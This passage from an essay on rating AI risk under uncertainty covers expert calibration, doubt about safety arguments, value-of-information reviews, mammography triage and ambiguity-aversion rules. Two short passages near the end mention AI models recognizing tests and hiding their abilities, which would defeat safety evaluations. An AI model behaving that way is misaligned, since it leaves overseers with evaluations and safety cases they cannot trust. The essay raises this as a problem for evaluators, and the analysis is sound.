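Modest doubt therefore hardly matters, while doubt spanning several orders of magnitude can matter more than the best guess does.

This affects ratings because risk tiers often run in powers of ten. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of AI harms in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. If a band runs from 1 to 10 in 10,000, the estimate from the expert who is unsure by a factor of 10 stays in that band, but the estimate from the expert who is unsure by a factor of 100 belongs in the next one up. Model B's median is 0.1% although its mean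 is 1%, so a rating based on a best guess would put it a full band below Model A.

Engineers have had the same problem when rating safety software. The standard IEC 61508 uses levels that each cover a tenfold range in the average probability of failure. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, considered a system whose most likely failure probability was 0.003, in the middle of the level from 0.001 to 0.01. If an assessor was less than about 67% confident that the system met that level, the mean failure probability fell in the next, worse level. They also asked 12 experts to judge a real case. The group was about 90% confident that the system met the level, but the mean failure probability from their judgments was 0.01, on the boundary.

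Bloomfield and colleagues take this as support for safety assessors' habit of rating a system one level worse than the evidence suggests when they are unsure of it. The arithmetic justifies this habit because the assessors start from the most likely value, but it would not if they started from the mean.

An institution can avoid the problem by asking experts for a mean, or by calculating one from their full range. But a calculated mean depends heavily on assumptions about rates outside the expert's interval. In the widest case in the table, 88% of the mean comes from rates above the interval, and the expert has said only that there is a 5% chance the rate is that high. If that 5% were all placed at 1 in 100, the top of the interval, the mean would be about 11 in 10,000 instead of 50. Correcting for overconfidence raises the mean. If intervals that extend a factor of 10 either way contain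 the true rate only 70% of the time instead of 90%, the mean is about 12 in 10,000 instead of 2.7.

Risk models that multiply several steps can accumulate the error. With three independent quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, multiplying the best guesses gives about half the true mean. Simulations that draw from the experts' whole ranges, as in the cyberattack models described earlier, avoid this underestimate.

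Even multiplying means can give the wrong expected harm if the steps are linked. A model that turns out more capable than expected may make attacks both more likely to succeed and more damaging. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, attacks succeed 1% of the time and each success causes 100 units of harm. In the other, they succeed 3% of the time and each success causes 300. Multiplying the average success rate of 2% by the average harm of 200 gives an expected harm of 4 units per attack. The correct figure is 5, the average of 1 and 9. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

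### When the argument may be wrong

A very low estimate has a further weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, and the report's one in a billion adds almost nothing. The reader's estimate should be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

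Serious flaws in risk analyses are common enough to matter in practice. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, which they failed to predict because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to bound.

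That accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but if it hadn't survived, no one would have been around to observe it. When they corrected for this, they got an upper bound on the risk of less than one in a trillion per year, so it still looked negligible.

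Rearranging the formula shows when doubt about an argument should raise an estimate:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)].

Doubt about an argument raises the risk estimate only if the risk would be higher were the argument wrong. If the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. For a moderate estimate, doubt may have little effect or may lower it. Suppose a panel puts a risk at 10% and there is a one in five chance that its reasoning is badly wrong. If the risk in that case would be 20%, the estimate rises to 12%, and if it would be 2%, the estimate falls to 8.4%. Many expert estimates of AI catastrophe are in this moderate range, so distrust of the reasoning behind them is not in itself a reason to raise them.

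### Guessing the risk if the argument fails

The weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give it, yet the result depends mostly on that guess. In their own example, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the result from about one in a million to two in a billion.

"Probing the Improbable" partly avoids the difficulty by working backwards from an acceptable level of harm. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. With 6.5 billion people alive, suppose society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running it. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that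 limit. The paper holds that nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it. The calculation shows that the safety case needs evidence for this figure, though it doesn't establish the actual risk.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) takes a harsher view of the same collider. It suggests a chance of one in 10 or one in 100 that the safety assessment is in error, and argues that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. The limit is correct, but it is a poor estimate of the risk because it treats every error as if it led to disaster. Part of the evidence for the error rate is that about one in ten statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. According to Ord and colleagues, those flaws were largely rounding and transcription errors, which often do not change the conclusion.

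Software engineers have worked out what the ceiling implies. Suppose an engineer claims that a system's failure probability is no more than y, and has a doubt x that the claim is true. In the least favourable case, the system fails with probability y if the claim is right and fails every time if it is wrong. Bishop and colleagues show that the probability of failure on the next use is therefore at most

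(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

This is the flawed-argument formula, with the risk set to 1 if the argument is flawed. An engineer who is 99% confident in a risk figure of 1 in 10,000 gets an upper bound of about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt about the figure. To bound the risk at 1 in 1,000, the engineer would need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim that it is 1 in 10,000.

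Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative for practical use until the system has some record of working. With 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 5 in 10,000, the bound is 105 in 10,000 before the first use and 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 uses without failure. It falls this quickly because a system that always fails would fail on its first use, and one that often fails would rarely get through 50. But the calculation assumes that past uses are representative of future ones and that somebody notices every failure. AI misuse fits neither assumption well, since attackers look for uses nobody has tried and a developer may never learn that its model helped an attacker.

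Another way to improve the bound is to assume a defensible upper limit on the accident probability if the claim is wrong, rather than assuming an accident is certain. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take a claimed accident probability of one in a billion, 99% confidence in that claim, and a fallback limit of one in a thousand if it is wrong. The bound is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Even a claim of zero risk would leave it at about one in 100,000, so only more confidence in the claim or a lower fallback limit would reduce it noticeably.

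Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that safety analyses often contain the material for such a fallback. This material would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators are happy to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right. An AI developer that argues its model can't help attackers could likewise estimate how much harm its monitoring and access limits would prevent if that argument were wrong.

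### Putting a number on a safety case

These calculations need a figure for confidence in the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports an attempt to get one for an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The researchers worked on a small fragment of it, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and shutting the system down within one more. These claims and the assumptions that connect them to their evidence and to the conclusion make up the fragment's seven parts.

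The simplest method assumes the parts are independent and multiplies the confidence in each. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90%, multiplication gave about 20% for the whole fragment and the cautious method gave zero. The researchers made up those inputs, so the results don't describe any real system. Regardless of those inputs, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The researchers thought this would be very hard to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

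Such methods can also penalize thoroughness, since a team that writes down one more uncertain assumption gets a lower score than a team that leaves it out. In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby, two developers of the framework behind both methods, withdrew their general recommendation of them. They write in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that the methods give very low values almost regardless of the argument. They still consider the methods appropriate in some cases, and they discuss the seven-day shutdown as an example of steps that build on one another. A late detection can ruin the whole plan, no matter how well the other steps go.

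When two independent arguments support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts instead. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and a separate analysis of the code leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%. For AI, independence is hard to establish because a model that recognizes when it is being tested could invalidate several arguments at once.

A developer can be 95% confident in a safety case and face far less than a 5% chance of catastrophe, because the case can be wrong without catastrophe following. Suppose the case argues that the annual probability of a particular harm is at most 1 in 10,000. If harm were certain whenever the argument failed, the overall bound would be about 5%. If other evidence limits the probability of harm to 1% even when the argument fails, the bound is about 6 in 10,000 (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01), more than eighty times lower. As Touzet and colleagues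 point out, safety cases aren't meant to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, so the probability of harm if the argument fails has to come from a separate risk model.

### Could this inflate any risk?

If every argument might be flawed, it seems that someone could make any activity look intolerable by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger gets money by promising an enormous but extremely unlikely reward.

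Ord and colleagues consider someone who drops a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A second, independent safety argument also reduces the chance that every argument has failed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own method could be wrong too. If there is a 90% chance that it is, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

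The pencil reply works less well for AI, because some of the ways AI could cause harm are plausible. For example, a model that writes malware for defenders can also write it for criminals. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public debate, gives a different reply. It argues that the Pascal's mugging objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection, but it also removes the reason to expect a flawed argument to have understated the danger, so people who put the risk at 10% can't use the formula to push it higher.

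The formula does apply to a developer that reports a very low risk, as Anthropic did for automated research in February 2026. When METR found that claim inadequately supported, a reader who had relied entirely on Anthropic's argument should have raised their estimate of the risk. The size of the increase depended on what else could prevent a catastrophe.

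## When is a deeper review worth its cost?

A decision-maker who cares only about expected harm has no reason to rate Model B above Model A, but may still have good reason to examine only B. That reason is the value of information, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something before making it.

### How to price information

Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a textbook from 1961, treated the value of information as part of a general theory of experiments and decisions. The method compares the best decision available now with the decisions someone could make after learning more. Write L(a, θ) for the loss from taking action a when the unknown facts are θ. The expected value of perfect information is then

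EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E[minₐ L(a, θ)].

The first term is the lowest average loss the decision-maker can get by picking one action before learning the facts. The second is the average loss if they learn the facts first and then pick the best action. It is still an average because nobody knows in advance what they will learn.

Information has value only if some possible finding would change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of halving air pollution from traffic. Its model predicts about 375 fewer strokes a year, with a 95% range from roughly 120 to 800, and the decision-maker will adopt a policy only if it prevents more than 500 a year. The current estimate favours rejection, but research might reverse the decision because the true figure could be above 500. If the threshold were 1,000,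 research would be worth almost nothing, even though the range would be just as wide.

In a 1966 article, the engineer Ronald Howard argued that measuring information only by how much uncertainty it removes ignores what the outcomes are worth to the person deciding. Even a high chance of being wrong doesn't guarantee that information is worth much. In an example from *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), the best current choice among three treatments has a 60% chance of being the wrong one, yet perfect information would raise the average benefit only from 13 to 15 units of health per patient.

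### Solving the example

The safeguards cost 50 units and are worth adding only when the probability of harm is above 5%. No plausible estimate of that probability for Model A is above 2%. A review of Model A is therefore worth nothing, because the developer would release it without the safeguards whatever the review found.

Model B has two possible true figures:

| True probability of harm | Chance | Loss without safeguards | Loss with safeguards |
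|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 | 50 |
| 9.1% | 10% | 91 | 50 |

Without a review, the developer's best option is to release B without safeguards, at an expected loss of 10 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91). A perfect review would let it add safeguards only when they are needed, reducing the expected loss to 5.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50). The review is therefore worth up to 4.1 units. This gain comes entirely from the one case in ten in which B needs safeguards, where the review would reduce the loss from 91 to 50.

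Two systems with the same risk level can therefore deserve different scrutiny, even if the institution has no special aversion to uncertainty. But the calculation is only reliable if the experts' ranges are well calibrated. If A's assessors are overconfident and there is a 2% chance that A's true figure is also 9.1%, a perfect review of A is worth about 0.8 units (0.02 × 41). An institution should widen its experts' ranges to match their track record before it checks whether those ranges cross a threshold.

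Fenwick and colleagues use the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a review can be worth. If a review of B costs more than 4.1 units, it isn't worth doing and needs no further analysis. If it costs less, it may still not be worth doing, because real reviews make mistakes.

### Reviews that make mistakes

B is "dangerous" if its true figure is 9.1% and "safe" if it is 0.1%. Suppose a review flags 70% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. The chance that B is dangerous and flagged is 7% (0.1 × 0.7), and the chance that it is safe and flagged is 9% (0.9 × 0.1). The review therefore flags B 16% of the time, and more than half of those flags are false alarms.

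After a flag, the probability that B is dangerous rises from 10% to about 44% (7/16). The estimated probability of harm becomes

0.44 × 9.1% + 0.56 × 0.1% ≈ 4%.

That is four times the original estimate but still below 5%, so the developer would release B without safeguards anyway. Without a flag, the estimate falls to about 0.4%, which leads to the same decision. The developer would learn a good deal about B from this review, but the review would be worth nothing because neither result would change the decision.

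If the review instead wrongly flags only 2% of safe cases, false alarms drop to 1.8% of all cases (0.9 × 0.02), and the review flags 8.8% of all cases in total. About 80% of flagged cases are now dangerous, which puts the estimate after a flag at about 7.3%. The developer then adds safeguards at a cost of 50 instead of accepting an expected loss of about 72.6, saving about 22.6. Since this happens 8.8% of the time, the review is worth about 2.0 units (0.088 × 22.6), roughly half the value of a perfect one. With the catch rate still at 70%, the review is worth nothing once it wrongly flags more than about 6.5% of safe cases.

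*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that the value of information can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore a signal, although some theories of choice under ambiguity allow exceptions. But the definition assumes that people use the signal optimally. If an institution automatically imposed safeguards after every flag, its expected loss would rise from 10 with no review to about 11.5 with the cruder review, because the loss from protecting safe models would exceed the harm avoided.

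A second review can make a crude first one useful. Suppose the developer repeats the 70%/10% review on flagged cases, using a different method whose errors are independent of the first method's. Two flags raise the estimate to about 7.7%, enough to change the decision, and the sequence is worth about 1.6 units before its costs. The developer needs the second review only 16% of the time. Independence matters a great deal because a quirk of style that makes a safe model trigger a false alarm in one test may do the same in a similar test.

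### Which uncertain systems to examine

A review's value also depends on how close the current estimate is to the threshold. Suppose Model C has the same two possible figures as B but is 60% likely to be dangerous. Its expected probability of harm is 5.5%, so without a review the developer would add safeguards, at a cost of 50 units. The crude review with 10% false alarms, which was useless for B, is worth about 10 units for C. If the review doesn't flag C, its expected probability of harm falls to 3.1%, and the developer can release it without the safeguards.

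In C's case, scrutiny is worthwhile because it can allow the developer to remove a precaution. Anthropic was in a similar position with Claude Opus 4, when it put protections in place first and continued testing. Perfect information about a model of this kind is worth most, about 22 units, when the estimate is exactly at the 5% threshold, because the developer then has the least reason to prefer either action. Its value falls as the estimate moves away from the threshold in either direction.

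These calculations support further review when the plausible range for a system's probability of harm crosses a decision threshold and the available tests can show which side of it the system is on. A wide range alone does not justify more review, because every value in it may lead to the same decision. If experts put the probability of harm anywhere between 10% and 60%, every value in that range justifies the safeguards, so the developer can add them without first narrowing the range. It would need to know more if it also faced a decision with a threshold inside the range, such as withholding the model if the probability is above 30%.

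The same reasoning helps a reviewer decide which part of a risk model to investigate. Fenwick and colleagues point out that the most uncertain input is not necessarily the one most worth studying. In a model of cyberattacks, for example, the number of attackers may be the hardest quantity to estimate. But if no plausible number would move the total across a threshold, and a finding about the AI's ability to write malware would, the money should go to testing that ability. They also warn against leaving out an input because nobody has data on it, since that treats the least understood quantity as if it were known exactly.

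### Delay and staged release

A review takes time as well as money. Suppose that B's figures cover a year of use, that harm and the cost of safeguards accumulate evenly, and that a perfect review takes five weeks, about a tenth of the year. If the developer releases B immediately and adds safeguards when the review finds a danger, it still gains about 3.7 of the 4.1 units. Holding B back until the review ends would gain only the other 0.4, so it makes sense only if going without the model for five weeks loses less than that.

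Publishing B's weights would change this, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. A review after release could no longer protect the people who use those copies or are harmed by them. Waiting would then be worth the full 4.1 units, ten times as much as before, although B's risk level and the experts' uncertainty would be unchanged. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to finish the review before release, even for an institution that would let a reversible release go ahead.

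Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies deciding whether to adopt AI, explains that a firm should generally require more than a small expected profit before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain return. The study also distinguishes waiting, which lets a firm observe outside progress, from running a pilot, which costs money but teaches the firm things about its own use of AI that it wouldn't learn by waiting.

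Health systems can offer a new treatment to everyone eligible while studies continue ("approval with research") or only to study participants ("only in research"). Fenwick and colleagues say the second option may be better when adoption involves irrecoverable costs, such as new buildings, although it denies other patients a treatment that may well be the best available. An AI developer makes a similar choice between a general release with continued testing and a limited release to vetted users.

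Limiting access reduces harm during a review only if the harm depends on how many people have access. It would do little against a danger that one malicious user could exploit, or against theft of the weights. Drawing on earlier research, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cautions more generally that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a bounded downside, and a meaningful decision still to make. A developer that has promised customers and investors a launch date may call its first stage a trial even though it has little intention of stopping.

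A slow review can also lose its value before it ends. Fenwick and colleagues multiply the value of information by the number of people whose treatment it could affect. In their example, 2 units of health per patient are worth about $47 million over five years with 100 patients a year, but such totals depend heavily on how long the decision stays relevant. A laboratory study of one AI model may be out of date in months, as Anthropic found with its trial on biological risk. A longer wait can be justified for research on a question that applies to many models, such as how much a certain kind of advice helps a novice.

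### Evidence from breast cancer screening

Researchers have measured the results of a rule that sends uncertain cases to a further examiner in breast cancer screening. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) evaluates an AI system that scores each mammogram for signs of cancer. If the score is very low or very high, the system decides by itself. Otherwise, it refers the exam to a radiologist. The table gives the results for 82,851 exams from two German screening sites that supplied none of the training data.

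| Reader | Cancers found | Healthy exams correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI, with uncertain exams referred | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologists overall but better on the exams it was confident about, so dividing the work between them worked better than using either alone. The system correctly cleared 63% of exams without a radiologist. These results come from a simulation on past exams. It assumed that radiologists would accept all the system's confident decisions, and it counted only cancers that screening had already found. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

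A Dutch study tested whether uncertain exams are also more dangerous. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes another simulation on past data, in which AI alone read the 38% of exams for which its result was certain and two radiologists read the rest. This strategy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every exam, and recalled almost the same number of women for more tests.

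The AI was much worse at telling cancers from healthy exams when it was uncertain. It scored 0.87 on uncertain exams and 0.96 on certain ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet cancer was no more common in the uncertain group, at 8.6 per 1,000 exams against 9.8 in the certain group, a difference within the margin of error. Leibig and colleagues likewise found about the usual cancer rate among referred exams. Low confidence was therefore a sign that the AI was likely to misread an exam, not that the woman was likely to be ill. Raising the rating for uncertain exams would have classed more than 60% of the women as high-risk without evidence that they were.

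A review trigger misses confident errors, but these were rare when AI read mammograms in everyday use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites that used a later version of Vara's system. Radiologists still read every exam, and they found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 exams that the AI tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. The true number of errors may be higher, because the count leaves out cancers that everyone missed and radiologists spent less time on exams tagged as normal. Even so, the AI's record is far better than that of the security officials in Friedman's survey.

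Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The radiologists chose when to use it, so some other difference may explain part of the gain. Besides referring doubtful cases, the system warned radiologists when they had cleared an exam that it had rated suspicious with high confidence, and 204 women received a cancer diagnosis after a radiologist accepted such a warning. An institution could also have a second assessor challenge confident judgments as well as uncertain ones.

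The trial with the strongest design in this field assigned scrutiny by estimated risk rather than by confidence in the estimate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an exam. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives a rate of 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 under standard double reading. Reviewing by risk can evidently work well too, at least when the risk score is good, but the trial did not compare it with reviewing by confidence.

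Screening is well suited to a review trigger. Leibig and colleagues could set their thresholds using a large collection of past exams with known outcomes, and most second looks take a radiologist less than a minute or two. For the review to help, the second examiner also has to be good at the cases the first finds hard. An AI developer has few comparable past cases and often no test that settles the question, so it can't assume that its confidence scores will sort cases as well as they do in screening, or that a deeper review will resolve them.

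Unlike a mammogram, an AI model may also change its behaviour in response to being examined. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) expects AI evaluation to differ meaningfully from other kinds of testing and recommends using game theory to examine safety arguments that rest on tests. If dangerous models recognize a test and hide their abilities, the test will catch fewer of them. For Model B, the review with a 2% false alarm rate loses all its value once it catches fewer than about 22% of dangerous cases, and a developer that doesn't know about the hiding would keep paying for it.

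## What do theories of choice under ambiguity recommend?

So far the comparison of Models A and B has counted only average losses, but many people also dislike uncertain odds even when the average loss is the same. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether this is a mistake. If it isn't, an institution could reasonably treat B as worse than A even though experts give both the same 1% chance of causing harm.

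### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour, and the other could hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls. A player picks a colour and an urn, draws a ball, and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

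No single probability can explain these choices. Suppose a player thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is p. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that p is below 1/2. Preferring it for a bet on black implies that 1 − p is below 1/2, so p must also be above 1/2.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second choice differs from the first only in that yellow wins under both bets. Under the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage, an outcome that pays the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice between them.

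Leading theorists disagreed about whether to follow the axioms under ambiguity. Ellsberg reported that Robert Schlaifer followed them, while Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty and thought about it further. Savage was among those who still wanted to violate them after reflection.

Ellsberg used the word ambiguity for what bothered these people about the unknown urn. Ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information about the odds. Someone with plenty of information can therefore still face high ambiguity if the sources conflict, as they often do when several teams test the same AI model. The examples show that many thoughtful people care about ambiguity, but not how much an institution should care. Later theorists proposed rules for how much weight to give it, and those rules lead to different recommendations for Model B.

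### Three rules applied to Models A and B

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each option by its worst average result across a set of plausible probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, call this the most popular model of ambiguity. It is usually known as maxmin expected utility, and the value of an option f is

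V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over every P in C,

where C is the set of plausible probabilities and u measures how good each outcome is. With losses instead of gains, the decision-maker looks for the highest average loss and picks the option for which it is smallest.

Releasing Model B without safeguards has a worst-case expected loss of 91 units (a 9.1% probability of harm times a loss of 1,000). Safeguards cost 50 units, so the developer adds them. Model A's probability of harm is at most 2%, so its worst-case expected loss is 20 units. This is less than the cost of safeguards, so the developer can release Model A without them.

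This rule ignores how likely the worst case is. It would treat B the same way if the 9.1% figure had a 1% chance of being right instead of 10%. The result therefore depends heavily on which figures the analyst includes in the set. If the analyst uses the smallest set with at least a 90% chance of containing the truth, B's set contains only 0.1%, and release appears to carry almost no risk. If the analyst requires 95%, the set must also include 9.1%.

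Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, show what a decision-maker can gain from such a set. An analyst recommends an action and gives an upper limit on its loss, which is too low with probability at most α. The decision-maker can always fall back on a safe default with a known cost d, where all losses run from 0 to 1. If they accept the recommendation only when the analyst's limit is no higher than d, their average loss is at most

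d + α(1 − d).

In the example, d is 0.05 because safeguards cost 50 units out of a possible 1,000. The guaranteed maximum average loss is 59.5 units when α is 1% and 97.5 units when α is 5%. But this guarantee holds only if the limit fails as rarely as the analyst claims. People in Yaniv and Foster's experiments gave 95% intervals that missed the true value 57% of the time, and that miss rate would raise the guaranteed maximum to about 590 units.

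A milder rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If w is the weight on the worst case, the score for releasing B is

91w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 90w.

This exceeds 50 when w is above about 0.54, so a slightly pessimistic developer adds safeguards and an evenly balanced one doesn't. A never needs safeguards, since even its worst case is 20. The weight expresses the developer's caution, and testing the model cannot determine what it should be.

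Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that does use the odds of each case. The value of an option is

E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

The decision-maker first finds the average result under each possible probability π and applies a curve φ to it. They then average these values, weighting each by μ, the probability that its π is correct. If φ is a straight line, this method gives ordinary expected value. If φ bends so that bad averages count for more, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity.

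Squaring the losses is one such curve. For B it gives an equivalent loss of

√(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 91²) ≈ 28.8,

which is below 50, so the developer releases B without safeguards. Raising losses to the fourth power and then taking the fourth root gives 51.2, and B just qualifies for them. A system with a known 1% risk would score 10 under either curve, because the decision-maker averages over ordinary chance before applying the curve. The extra 18.8 or 41.2 units come entirely from doubt about the probability. This is a raised rating in mathematical form: with the squared curve, the developer treats B like a system with a known risk of about 2.9%.

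The table also shows the most a developer following each rule would pay for a perfect review of B, if the developer could decide on safeguards after seeing the result.

| Rule | Score for releasing A | Score for releasing B | Choice for B without a review | Most a perfect review of B is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 | 10 | Release | 4.1 |
| Worst case | 20 | 91 | Safeguards | 0 |
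| 60% worst case, 40% best case | 14 | 55 | Safeguards | 19.6 |
| Smooth, squared losses | Below 20 | 28.8 | Release | About 19 |
| Smooth, fourth power | Below 20 | 51.2 | Safeguards | About 34 |

Moderate aversion to ambiguity makes the review several times more valuable, but a developer that follows the worst-case rule has no reason to pay for it. In the worst case, the review finds that B is dangerous, and the developer pays for both the review and the safeguards. Adding the safeguards immediately, without a review, costs only 50. An institution therefore can't defend a review trigger by appealing to extreme caution, which supports raising the rating and skipping the review.

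Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, points out an objection to the smooth model's use of precise odds, which is that anyone who can say that B has a 10% chance of being dangerous can multiply through to get 1%, and might as well use that figure. A 20% chance of a 50% chance of winning a prize is a 10% chance of winning it, and treating the two differently looks like a failure to multiply. The economist Massimo Marinacci, one of the model's inventors, replies that randomness in the world and ignorance of how the world works are different sources of uncertainty, and that people may reasonably feel differently about them. Critics also doubt whether the model separates ambiguity from people's attitudes to it. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, challenges that separation with two thought experiments, though the model's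 inventors reject the criticism.

### Hill's theory of confidence and stakes

Multiplying all the harms and costs by the same factor doesn't change which option the rules in the table favor. If the harm from B were 1 unit instead of 1,000 and safeguards cost 0.05 instead of 50, each rule would lead to the same choice. Yet people commonly act on a hunch when little depends on it and want better grounds when a lot does. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) turned this habit into a formal rule that requires more confidence in a probability judgment as the stakes of the decision rise.

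Hill represents a person's beliefs as a series of sets of probabilities, each inside the next. The larger the set, the less precise the judgments it supports, but the more confidence the person has in them. Hill compares the sets to a scientific community, with a few leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone in the field. A claim deserves some confidence if only the leading scientists agree on it, and much more if the whole field does.

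A separate function, the cautiousness coefficient, matches each decision to one of these sets according to its stakes. In one version of the theory, the decision-maker then applies the worst-case rule to the set:

value of f = min E_p[u(f)], taken over every p in D(f),

where D(f) is the set that the stakes call for. Suppose B's experts are moderately confident that its probability of harm is 0.1%, but highly confident only that it is no more than 9.1%. A developer could rely on the 0.1% figure for a small internal trial and release B there without safeguards. For a public release it would have to use the wider set, and the worst case of 91 would call for them.

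Hill's theory also separates belief from caution, which the ordinary worst-case rule does not. Suppose an expert following that rule uses a range from 25% to 75% for a bet on an urn whose contents nobody has seen. Others can't tell from the range alone whether the expert knows something about the urn or is just less cautious than someone who uses 0% to 100%. In Hill's theory, two people with the same beliefs can use different sets of probabilities because one is more willing to rely on beliefs held with little confidence. For public decisions, Hill concludes that experts should rank the beliefs by confidence and policymakers should set the cautiousness coefficient.

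This division of labour suits a system of graded scrutiny. Policymakers decide how much confidence a release requires, experts report how much they have, and any shortfall shows where more evidence is needed. A poorly understood model that can do little damage might then need no review, whereas a rule based on confidence alone would require one.

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) comes even closer to a review trigger, because it treats preferences as indeterminate when confidence is too low for the stakes. One way to apply this is to prefer an option only if it does better under every probability in the relevant set. For a public release of B, safeguards do better at 9.1% and worse at 0.1%, so neither option is preferred. Hill discusses ways to choose anyway, but an institution could also treat the lack of a preference as a reason to order a review.

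A traditional objection to abandoning ordinary probabilities is that an opponent could sell you a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hill shows that his approach avoids this problem because it allows different prices for buying and selling the same bet. For example, if an urn holds 100 balls, with at least 10 black and at least 20 white, a cautious person might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, and demand at least $800,000 to sell the same bet. This person will turn down many trades but can't be forced into a certain loss.

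The theory requires more confidence when the stakes are higher, but an institution still has to choose how much, and experts who are too confident in their narrow ranges will supply a misleading ranking. The theory is more useful for dividing responsibility than for calculating the right amount of scrutiny.

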